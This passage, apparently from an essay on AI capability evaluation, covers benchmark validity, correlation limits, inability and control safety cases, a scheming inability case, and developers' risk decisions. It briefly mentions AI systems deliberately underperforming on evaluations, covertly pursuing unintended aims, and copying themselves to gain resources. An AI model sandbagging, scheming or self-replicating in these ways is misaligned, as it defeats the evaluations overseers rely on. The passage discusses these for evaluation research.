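An evaluator who ran only the two exams would see a correlation of 0.65 in both patterns and might conclude in both that knowledge and fault-finding go together. She would be right in pattern 1, where the correlation drops only to 0.60 when the two abilities are tested in different formats, and tests of the same ability correlate most strongly. In that pattern, a knowledge exam would account for 36% of the variation in how well models find faults when working with a person.

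In pattern 2 the correlation falls from 0.65 to 0.05 once the format differs, so nearly all of it came from the shared multiple-choice format. The knowledge exam would account for about 0.25% of the variation in live fault-finding, which makes it useless as evidence of that ability. The exams are poor measures even of their own subjects, since each has a correlation of only 0.20 with a live session on the same ability.

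To tell the patterns apart, the evaluator needs results from live sessions, which are the expensive part. These results can come from a set of earlier models instead of the disputed model, provided that model resembles them.

Campbell and Fiske also warn that measuring two qualities by the same method can make a false theory look true. Suppose a theory predicts a high correlation between qualities A and B and none between A and C. A researcher who measures A and B with questionnaires and C by watching behaviour may get this result only because A and B shared a method. Campbell and Fiske therefore wanted researchers to check their measures before testing any theory about how the qualities are related.

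Even pattern 1 does not explain why the two abilities go together. Larger models might simply be better at both.

### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

Psychologists have never agreed on what must be true for a test to measure what it is meant to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three answers and argues that AI researchers should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's.

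The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends a causal account, on which a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in whoever takes the test and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben objects that this is too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than to behave like a person who reasons. A defender of Borsboom can point to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a model produce its behaviour. Researchers have found parts that correspond to the Golden Gate Bridge and to addition. Freiesleben accepts this as partial support but notes that nobody has found anything similar for an ability as broad as reasoning.

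Borsboom's better reply challenges the network itself. He wrote that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". Different causes can produce the same correlations, which was the reason for wanting a theory. Freiesleben answers that any real causes would produce systematic correlations, so a network that fits the data has at least met a necessary condition. That is true, but it doesn't help an evaluator choose between two theories that both fit.

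She can do better by changing one capability and checking whether the other changes with it. Cronbach and Meehl discuss pupils who receive coaching for a test. The test is a good measure of how well they function at school if the coaching also improves their schoolwork, and a poor one if it improves only their test scores. Developers can run the same experiment on a model by training it on virology questions and checking whether it then gives better laboratory advice. A network that includes predictions about such changes is much less exposed to Borsboom's objection than one made up only of correlations.

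The third account, from Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane, is inferential. It requires people to justify what they conclude from a score and what they do with it, including the consequences for those affected. Freiesleben objects that it covers the use of scores in detail but offers little on what they measure. He thinks this is a serious gap when researchers are still arguing about what "reasoning" means in a language model.

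The inferential side can reply that many claims don't need a theory of the underlying ability. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It is a small step to conclude that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but a very large one to conclude that it has reached expert-level mathematical reasoning, which involves much more than solving contest problems. A benchmark that fails to measure reasoning may still be good evidence that a system can answer the textbook questions.

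This reply is strong for disputed capabilities. An evaluator can observe whether novices complete a given procedure more often with a model than without it, and can argue about it without first deciding what virology ability is. Freiesleben himself suggests that the network account should borrow from the inferential one as attention moves to legal and ethical uses of scores, and Kane accepted that claims about abstract abilities usually need a network. The two accounts therefore conflict less than they appear to, and Freiesleben's argument applies more to broader disputed capabilities.

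### Borrowing a theory of human abilities

Freiesleben recommends that researchers design a network before they write any benchmark. His example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities that has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The middle level consists of broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and processing speed, each of which is a weighted combination of tasks. The top level is a general factor that accounts for the correlations among the broad abilities.

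In his procedure, a researcher first writes down the expected relations between abilities, for instance that reasoning rises with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence. The researcher then builds a benchmark for each task and checks that its questions are representative, that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task, and that it predicts the practical outcomes people want it to predict. Finally, the researcher combines the task scores into a score for each ability and compares the correlations between these scores with the expected relations.

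Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would not fit the theory. Either the benchmarks are bad or the theory is wrong about models, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since AI researchers have only recently begun to validate them carefully. But a researcher who follows this advice can protect almost any theory by blaming the tests. Cronbach and Meehl limit this defense by holding that nobody can keep claiming a test measures something after repeated negative results.

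Freiesleben has doubts about using CHC. It describes people, and he calls it "a non-trivial assumption" that the same relations would hold in something as different as a language model. He would still start with it, because it is well tested and because readers who see the word "reasoning" will assume it means what it means for people. But he expects that the network for models may turn out different.

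The little evidence available suggests he is right to worry. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower factors taken from CHC, and mostly failed to find them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that nobody should expect to transfer a whole theory of this kind to models without distorting it. Unlike people, models can memorise millions of test questions from the internet, and their abilities depend on a known design parameter such as size.

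### The structured capabilities model

Kearns starts with a model's size, which is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Larger models tend to do better at most things, and Kearns thought that earlier studies had handled size poorly. Factor analysis, which Burnell and colleagues and Ilić and Gignac used, leaves size out, so a factor that looks like general ability might really reflect size. Scaling laws predict performance from size or the computing power used in training, but often without identifying the capabilities that link these to performance.

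The structured capabilities model puts the two together:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

adjusted score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

In the first line, size can affect each capability by a different amount, and the remainder covers whatever else makes models of the same size differ. In the second line, a loading is how much a score depends on a capability. The error term covers quirks of a particular test, such as an answer format that confuses some models. Scores are adjusted for the chance of guessing correctly and for the S-shaped relation between ability and score.

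Kearns used a public website's test results for 4,395 openly available models. The results were scores on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as they change places. The average rank correlation between pairs of sets was 0.64. It was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size, so size explains only some of the tendency for scores to rise together.

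Kearns compared versions of the model with and without size. Including size improved two standard measures of fit that penalise complexity, but slightly worsened measures based only on how closely a model matches the data. All the versions fitted acceptably by the usual conventions.

Kearns also reports that the new structured model removes the dominant general factor. In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the scores shared. In the structured model, the largest two accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier work was mainly a stand-in for size, but the results don't really support this. A version with adjusted scores and no information about size produced almost the same split, at 41% and 37%, so the adjustment seems to be what broke up the dominant factor.

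The other comparison tested prediction. Kearns left out one of the 19 sets and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weakest 80% of results on the missing set to learn how those capabilities related to it, and predicted the strongest 20%. These predictions were compared with those from Ruan and colleagues' method, which summarises the scores with principal components and has no error term, and from a scaling law based on size alone.

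| Method | Average squared error on the strongest results |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components (Ruan and colleagues' method) | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Both methods that use other scores did far better than size alone. The structured model's lead over principal components is much less certain. It had the lower error on 12 of the 19 sets, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap between the average errors comes from one set, which tests working out when events happened. Without that set, the average errors are 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components.

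Every missing set came from the same benchmark as the rest and used the same multiple-choice format, although Kearns describes this as prediction for "out-of-distribution" benchmarks. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the study measured many abilities by one method, so it can't show how much the format contributed to the correlations. Predicting how well a model would coach a person would require extrapolating much further.

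The model is also not the tested theory that this view requires. Kearns derived the capabilities from the data and interpreted them afterwards. One seemed to involve simple counting and parsing, and another reasoning steps and an intuition for meaning. A third, which appeared mostly in the largest models, seemed to involve keeping track of a changing situation. These interpretations are reasonable guesses, and Kearns says the next step is to specify the capabilities in advance and see whether new data fit. Kearns also does not claim that the capabilities cause the scores.

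### What benchmark designers report

A theory linking two capabilities is of little use if the tests of them are poor. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well benchmark designers justify their tests. From 46,114 papers at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing up to 2024, they selected the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts answered a standard set of questions about each one.

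| What the paper did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models | 16.0% |

The first figure is less reassuring than it looks, because 47.8% of the definitions covered concepts whose meaning experts dispute, such as "harmlessness". Only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. To show convergent validity, a designer must at least compare the benchmark with similar ones, and nearly two thirds of the papers didn't do this.

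Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid measure of performance on such problems. Its designers also offered it as a way to study informal reasoning, but they said that the problems require both reading comprehension and logic, so a model could fail because it misread the question. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the two skills separately before drawing conclusions about reasoning.

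Most papers in the review had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review. A benchmark can still be valid even if its paper lacks a justification, but anyone who wants to use the scores as evidence about a different capability has to justify that step.

### If prediction works, why ask for a theory?

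An employer who finds that a block-stacking test predicts good workers doesn't need to know why. Cronbach and Meehl use this example themselves, and they accept that a test could predict sweating palms without anyone mentioning anxiety. Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks without relying on a theory of agency. Psychologists, too, have managed without much theory of the kind this view demands. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. If the standard is too high for psychology after several decades, it may be unreasonable to expect AI evaluators to meet it before the next model is released.

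The objection succeeds where evaluators have already measured the outcome they care about in other models. If they have tested twenty models for both virology knowledge and coaching, they can use the observed relation to estimate how well a twenty-first model coaches from its virology knowledge, as long as it is a similar kind of model. A theory would be welcome but wouldn't change the estimate much.

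Most disputed capabilities have to be estimated without a known correlation. Cronbach and Meehl contrast the person predicting sweaty palms with a counsellor who has to forecast how a client will behave in a situation that nobody has studied. The counsellor has to reason from a general idea of what anxiety does. An evaluator with no coaching results is in the same position. When she picks a virology exam over a chess benchmark as evidence about coaching, she is already relying on a theory about what coaching requires, and she may as well state it so that others can check it.

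Earlier successes can also conceal errors in an unstated theory. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher with an intelligence test that works well. Its best tasks all involve words and numbers, so the researcher decides that intelligence is skill with words. People with low scores also misread complicated instructions, which further supports this theory. Then a block-arranging test with mimed instructions turns out to measure the same ability. Anyone who had relied on the verbal theory would have predicted the opposite.

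Supporters of this view can overstate their case by treating an untested link as a weak one. Without a tested theory, nobody knows how strong the link between the two capabilities is. An evaluator who ignores a high virology score until someone validates the link is in effect setting the likelihood ratio to one, and she has no better grounds for that number than for two or three. If a mistake in one direction would do much more harm than a mistake in the other, she may have to act on a rough estimate.

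She can also test the link directly, on a smaller scale than a full theory would require. She could choose several models of similar size and general ability that differ in how much virology they know, and watch novices work with each. If the more knowledgeable models help novices more, she has evidence that virology knowledge itself makes a difference, and a reason to take the next model's score seriously.

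## The view that related tests can rule a capability out but not in

If one capability is a necessary part of another, an evaluator can rule out the second by showing that a model lacks the first, even without knowing exactly how strongly the two are linked. A pass on the first doesn't establish the second, because the other parts remain untested.

Suppose a procedure has five necessary steps, and an evaluator gives a system a 50% chance of being able to do each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it can do all five is about 3%. Learning that it can do the first step raises this to about 6%, and learning that it can do the first four raises it only to 50%. Learning that it can't do one of the five steps reduces the chance to zero.

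The steps of a real procedure are rarely independent, because models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. If the same ability governed all five steps, a single pass would raise the chance of completing the procedure from 50% to 100%. A pass therefore proves little only if the steps draw on different abilities. Failing a necessary step rules out completing the procedure however the steps are correlated, so even someone who distrusts both the general factor and untested theories can accept the claim about failures.

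### The inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, turn this reasoning into a way of arguing that an AI system is safe to release. A safety case, which six industries in the UK already use, is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues compare the arguments a developer could make to reasons for believing that a robber won't steal a diamond, such as that he is an infant or that he is in jail. In an inability argument, the AI system is like the infant, who would be harmless even if nobody restricted him, while in a control argument it is like the prisoner, who is harmless only as long as the jail holds.

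The inability argument has six premises:

1. A red team, which is a group of people who look for ways to cause harm, has identified the strategies that users or the system could follow if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system that fails them can't carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples such as human demonstrations.
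4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at the tasks.
5. The system will go on failing for as long as the developer plans to offer it, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the system are.

In one strategy that Clymer and colleagues consider, a system earns money online and copies itself until it has substantial resources. Their proxy task is to use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay. A system that can't do this is unlikely to support itself on the internet.

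It could still do so by avoiding the proxy. Someone might open the account for it, or it might find work on a site with a simpler registration form. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes a similar problem. A user could combine a model that is good at generating ideas but poor at carrying them out in detail with another that has the opposite strengths, and so do something that neither model can do alone. The argument therefore requires a step that neither a person nor another program can do for the system.

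The pass mark can also be too high. Another proxy in *Safety Cases* is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about biological weapons. A model that scores 45% fails, but it may still know the answers that a particular user lacks. A failure is reassuring only if the proxy is either easier than the harmful task or an unavoidable part of it.

Weak elicitation undermines the premises about fine-tuning. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the system on demonstrations by people who can do the task, because failure after such training is stronger evidence of inability than failure after a few attempts at better instructions. They consider failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its own successes, less informative. A system that never succeeds by chance receives no reward to learn from. Training on demonstrations can also fail if the examples are too few or too similar,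 or if the system could do the task by a method that nobody demonstrated. A system might also underperform deliberately, and evaluators have no established way to rule this out.

The premise that the system will go on failing is false if the system later improves. Users may write better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works through a plan. If the developer has published the model's parameters, or weights, anyone can train it further, and the developer can't withdraw it. Better scaffolding also weakens the comparison between the red team and the users, because a small team can't expect to find the best scaffolding for every task before a large number of users do.

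Clymer and colleagues address both problems with a margin of safety. Evaluators test the system on a series of tasks that get steadily harder, ending with the harmful one, and see how far it gets. If it manages only the easiest few, a moderate improvement in scaffolding will not make it dangerous. The same improvement might be enough for a system that completes nearly all the tasks, even though it also fails the last one.

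The argument also requires all six of its premises to be true. An evaluator who gives each premise a 95% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six together a probability of about 74%. The system may be harmless even if a premise is false, so the probability that it is harmless is at least that high, but this is a low minimum for a decision about catastrophic harm.

### A template for cyberattacks

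Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, develop an inability argument for cyber risk in much more detail. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down into parts specific enough to test.

| Part of the argument | Example from the template |
|---|---|
| Risk model: who attacks what, and how | A technical non-expert finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure |
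| Capability required | The model raises the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher |
| Proxy tasks | Two sets of exercises, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them |
| Threshold | A score that distinguishes an apprentice's performance from a non-expert's |
| Evaluation | Automated tests, with or without human help, or experiments with people using the model |

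The exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. They are easy to score, because the solver either finds the text or doesn't.

Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that if an AI model can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder ones. That is sensible if attacks rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for AI models as for people, but a model might be very bad at a task an apprentice finds easy and still be good at one that few experts can do.

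The template requires separate evidence that the tasks and the threshold are adequate. Tasks are adequate if they resemble the steps of a real attack or predict success at them. To choose a threshold, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices score using only internet search. They can ask experts to estimate these scores or measure them in an experiment, although volunteers may not try as hard as a real attacker.

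*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that evaluators should extend results on a proxy to less similar tasks only after those results have predicted performance on similar ones, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation in new data. That threshold seems lenient for an argument that a system lacks a capability. A proxy that explains 25% of the variation has a correlation of only 0.5 with the other task, so many systems that do badly on one will do well on the other.

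Goemans and colleagues list several ways the case for adequacy could fail. A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues recommend that outsiders check the selection. Scores on separate sets of exercises may also not reflect what the model could achieve by combining skills. And governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may not know which ones to consider.

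New kinds of attack are harder still to test for, because no one can write a proxy for an attack that hasn't been thought of yet. Under the template, the developer watches for such attacks after release and withdraws the model if necessary. This part of the argument depends on the developer's willingness to act, and Goemans and colleagues point out that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

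### What developers do in practice

Few developers publish anything as explicit as this template, but Google DeepMind did so for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its case concerns the risk that the model covertly pursues aims the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) summarises the argument that severe harm of this kind would require two abilities, and that proxy tasks indicate the model lacks at least one of them. Such an argument needs only one of the two claims of inability to be true.

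A second claim adds less support to a safety case if the same mistake can undermine both claims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which examines a revised version of the case, notes that both claims relied on the same method of proxy evaluation. It lists many weaknesses that would defeat an inability argument on its own, and favours removing the inability argument and relying on control measures.

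OpenAI has moved in the same direction with its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases that combine several layers of protection, such as monitoring models and isolating them from the internet, so that no single layer has to be perfect.

Inability still matters for less advanced models, for which a developer can often avoid most of this work. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of assessment. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one evaluators have already examined. A bottleneck assessment tests for an ability whose absence would prevent the harm, much as in the inability argument. A threat simulation has people or models attempt a large part of a harmful task under safe conditions. Benchmark comparisons take days, while bottleneck assessments can take a couple of weeks. Simulations are so demanding that developers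 may not run them for every model.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

The Frontier Model Forum says a relative capability assessment can support two arguments. If a new model is less capable than one that was safe without safeguards, it should be safe without them too. If it is about as capable as a model that needed certain safeguards, it should be safe with similar ones. The second argument requires the developer to apply those safeguards, so it can't justify releasing a new model's weights when the old model was available only through a monitored website.

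The comparison is only as reliable as the original judgement about the old model. An old model that evaluators examined thoroughly is a better reference than one that people consider safe only because it hasn't caused harm yet. Evaluators also have to test both models with the same instructions and tools, and make sure that neither saw the questions in training. If the new model scores lower because it refuses to answer, its score doesn't show that it knows less.

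Even a careful comparison assumes that the benchmarks track the disputed capability equally well in both models. The Forum recommends tests that correlate strongly with performance across many fields, so this method partly relies on the view that one general ability explains most scores. It can therefore miss an unusually specialised model. For example, a small model trained mainly on biological sequences might do worse than its predecessor on every general benchmark and still be more dangerous. A new ability, such as operating a computer, can cause the same problem, and the Forum advises developers to ask experts whether such an ability changes what an attacker could do.

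If the new model scores higher than every model already assessed, the developer can't cite a lower score as evidence that it is safe. The Forum says a modest improvement may still be acceptable if the model is far enough below the level of concern that even a large measurement error wouldn't matter. Closer to that level, a small gain on a benchmark could correspond to a significant gain in the dangerous capability, so the developer needs more direct tests.

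Small improvements can also add up. Suppose the level of concern is 10 points above the score of a model that evaluators tested thoroughly, and each later release scores 3 points higher than the last. Each release scores close to the one before it, but the fourth is 2 points past the level of concern. Developers can avoid missing this by always comparing a new model with the last one that had a full assessment, or by deciding in advance how large a gain or how long an interval will trigger a new full assessment.

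### A hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* sorts evidence about whether AI makes biological attacks more likely into four tiers, and argues that weaker evidence can still be worth having. It responds to critics of benchmarks, who often say that only a trial in a real laboratory could answer the question.

Theoretical arguments are the least convincing kind of evidence. They cost little and persuaded many people to take the risk seriously, but they don't convince anyone who doubts that ability in one field carries over to another. Evaluations are more convincing. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on another model costs a fraction of that. Uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who don't, give much more convincing evidence, but a large one costs millions of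 dollars, and researchers might manage one a year while developers release new models every few months.

Actual incidents and near misses are the strongest evidence, but nobody wants to wait for them. Even an incident might not settle the question. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have succeeded without AI, so it would be hard to prove that the AI made the difference.

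The tiers are ordered by how persuasive a well-designed study can be, so a negative result from a higher tier doesn't always outweigh a positive result from a lower one. If a model raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 30 people in each group would usually fail to detect the increase. People might read the result as showing no risk when, as SecureBio puts it, "this design can't see the risk". A benchmark on which the model made few errors could be better evidence than that trial.

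SecureBio holds that evaluations can help rule a capability out, because a model that clearly lacks the relevant knowledge is less likely to be dangerous. It adds that the reliability of this conclusion depends on how well the evaluation elicited the model's abilities. It also warns that wrongly ruling out a dangerous biological capability would be far worse than a false alarm. The first error could contribute to a catastrophe, while a false alarm might delay a useful product or make it refuse harmless questions.

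One problem with the view that related tests are mainly good for ruling capabilities out is that it means relying on them where mistakes are most serious. Incentives make this worse, because although developers usually want high scores, a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can save them money. SecureBio worries that a company could suppress its model's results while the underlying ability kept growing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that tests are generally not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

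That verdict is about practice. In principle, a model that can't complete a necessary step still can't complete the task. The verdict is also easier to accept for the most advanced models than for weak ones. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2, a language model from 2019, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and few people would demand an uplift study before agreeing. An evaluator can confidently rule out a capability when the model fails much easier tasks than the harmful one, despite serious attempts to help it succeed.

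### The burden of proof

People who agree about the evidence and the probability that a model is dangerous may still disagree about what to do, because they place the burden of proof differently. One policy is to release a model without special safeguards unless someone shows that it is dangerous, and another is to require safeguards unless the developer shows that it is not. If neither has been shown, the model would be released without special safeguards only under the first policy.

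In an invented example, an evaluator estimates a 20% probability that a model can coach a novice through a dangerous procedure. Safeguards would cost £5 million. If the model has the capability, releasing it without safeguards would cause £100 million of harm on average, and the safeguards would prevent 80% of that harm. If it lacks the capability, it would cause no such harm.

Without safeguards, the expected harm is 20% of £100 million, or £20 million. With them, it is £4 million, and the safeguards cost £5 million, for a total of £9 million. The developer should therefore use the safeguards, as it should at any probability above 6.25%. But nobody should announce that the model can coach a novice, because the evaluator estimates that this is four times as likely to be false as true.

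Suppose the model then fails a related test, and that systems with the capability fail it half as often as systems without it. The probability drops from 20% to 11%, which is still high enough to justify the safeguards. A second failure of the same strength, on a test whose errors are independent of the first test's, would lower it to 5.9%, which is too low to justify them. The costs determine how high the probability must be to justify the safeguards. Changing the burden of proof would change that threshold, but not the probability that the model has the capability.

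OpenAI made a decision of this kind in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, the company treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which under its rules required extra safeguards. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

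The company reasoned similarly about hacking a year later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. The company nevertheless paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it would slow development until the right safeguards were ready.

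A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a capability means that it thinks the evidence falls short of the threshold for ruling it out, not that the model probably has it. In the invented example, the developer could not rule out the capability at 11% or 20%, and could not have done so at 60% either. A reader who wants to know how likely the capability is needs to see the test results.

A company that sets its own burden of proof can also change it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported later in August that OpenAI was revising the framework that contains these thresholds.

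The European Union's AI Act puts part of the burden of proof on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities comparable to those of the most advanced models, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models have additional duties, including testing them and reducing any serious risks. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties.

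Training compute, like a benchmark score, is a related measure, and a rather crude one. More computation usually produces a more capable model, but better methods can produce the same capability with less. The presumption saves the regulator from having to prove that each large model is highly capable, and leaves the developer, who knows most about the model, to show why it might be an exception. It doesn't strengthen the relation between compute and capability. The Frontier Model Forum describes some developers using compute for the opposite purpose, to exempt models below a certain amount from full assessment unless they have specialised abilities.

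### What happens when models pass

An inability argument stops working once a model passes the proxy tests. Clymer and colleagues accept this limit. They rate tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence for current systems but give them the lowest rating for much more powerful ones. They reason that a system able to do half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

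Astra shows how quickly the argument can stop applying. On 1 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further evaluations had led the company to believe the model did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released it anyway two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity. OpenAI could no longer claim that the model lacked the dangerous capability, like the infant in Clymer and colleagues' comparison, and had to show that its protections would hold, like a secure jail.

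Supporters of the view can reply that ruling out a capability is useful even if the conclusion holds only for a limited time. A developer can release a weak model without expensive safeguards and use the time to prepare them for a stronger one. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited period, because new tools can bring out abilities that evaluators could not access when they ran their tests.

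Expiry is a bigger problem for the claim that related tests can't rule a capability in. Evaluators who accept this claim can answer every pass by writing a harder test and never have to conclude that a model is dangerous. They can avoid this by deciding beforehand what result would be enough to show the capability. Clymer and colleagues themselves are less strict than this view. They say that a developer can easily give evidence of a dangerous capability by showing that a system succeeds at an array of proxy tasks.

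Such an array proves more when it covers more of the harmful task. In the five-step example, a system that has passed a separate test of every step may still lose track of the plan or fail to recover from a mistake halfway through, but there is little other reason to doubt that it could complete the task. In cybersecurity, evaluators can often remove the remaining doubt by letting a model attempt a complete attack on an isolated network. A comparable test is much harder to arrange in biology.

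## Do correlations among earlier models hold for a new one?

An evaluator needs a pattern found among earlier models to hold for a new one, whether she predicts from general ability, tests a theory or compares the new model with an old one.

### How much a correlation leaves open

The median correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between benchmarks sounds high, but it leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose that earlier models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread around the average, of 15 points. If an evaluator predicts these scores from a second benchmark using a straight line, and the two have a correlation of r, the spread of her errors is:

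remaining spread = original spread × √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.73 leaves 68% of the original spread, or about 10 points. She could also say that the second benchmark explains 53% of the variance, which is the square of the correlation and the measure *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) uses to judge predictions. Both statements are correct, but the second sounds more impressive. She would need a correlation of 0.87 to halve the spread of her errors. These figures are only illustrations, because the formula needs an ordinary linear correlation and Epoch AI measured rank correlation.

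An argument with two steps leaves much more open. Let A be a written virology test, B a test of troubleshooting experiments, and C success at coaching a novice. If the evaluator knows how A correlates with B and how B correlates with C, the correlation between A and C must lie in this range:

r(AB) × r(BC) ± √[(1 − r(AB)²) × (1 − r(BC)²)]

If both known correlations are 0.73, the unknown correlation between A and C can be anywhere from about 0.07 to 1. If A and C are related only through B, their correlation is the product of the two known ones, 0.53, and predicting C from A leaves 85% of C's original spread. If both known correlations are 0.6, the range runs from −0.28 to 1, so models that do better on the written test could tend to be worse at coaching.

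### Shared trends and narrow ranges

Two benchmarks can also be highly correlated just because scores on both improve over time. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.85 with release date, but among models released on the same day, scores on one don't predict scores on the other. Across all models, their correlation would still be 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, which is almost exactly Epoch AI's median.

An evaluator who knows the release dates, T, can estimate the correlation that remains among models of the same age:

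[r(AB) − r(AT) × r(BT)] ÷ √[(1 − r(AT)²) × (1 − r(BT)²)]

In the invented example, only 0.03 would remain if the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, and 0.46 would remain if they had a correlation of 0.85.

A shared trend is still useful for predicting that a typical 2026 model will beat a typical 2023 model on both benchmarks. But it doesn't help determine which of two models released in the same month is better at coaching novices. The trend may also stop without warning if developers keep improving the measured capability but lose interest in the other.

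Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises its correlations, but this affects some benchmarks more than others. Its time horizon data cover models from 2019 to 2025, while Fiction.liveBench, a test of how well models follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. The order of models released so close together is more likely to differ between benchmarks.

When models' scores span a narrower range, the correlation between two benchmarks falls even if the relation between them stays the same. Suppose the correlation is 0.73 among all models, and the evaluator then looks only at recent ones, whose scores on the first benchmark are half as spread out. Her predictions of their scores on the second benchmark are off by as many points as before, but those errors are larger compared with the differences between the models, so the correlation falls to 0.47. The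 size of past errors in points is therefore a better guide than the correlation to how well she can predict a new model's score.

### How BenchPress fills in missing scores

Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research measured errors of this kind in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. Their method, BenchPress, predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the ones it has. In May 2026 they gathered published results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly from the models' developers. Most models had results for only a small share of the benchmarks, so the 2,604 scores covered 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

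BenchPress works in four steps:

1. It converts each percentage score, s, to log(s / (100 − s)), which reverses the S-shaped curve used in the ECI. On the new scale, going from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as going from 50% to 55%.
2. It rescales the benchmarks so that they all have the same average and spread.
3. It fits the equation below to the known scores and uses it to predict the missing ones.
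4. It converts the predictions back to percentages.

predicted score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + (u₁ × v₁ + u₂ × v₂)

The model's offset is how far its known scores are above or below the average, and the benchmark's offset is the same measure for the benchmark. The two u values belong to the model and the two v values to the benchmark. BenchPress sets the u and v values so that its predictions are as close as possible to the known scores, with a penalty on large values to reduce fitting to noise.

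On a hypothetical benchmark with an average score of 50% and a spread of one unit on the converted scale, a model with an offset of 0.5 would have a predicted score of 62% without the last term. If the model's u values are 0.4 and −0.2 and the benchmark's v values are 1 and 0.5, the last term adds 0.3 and the prediction rises to 69%.

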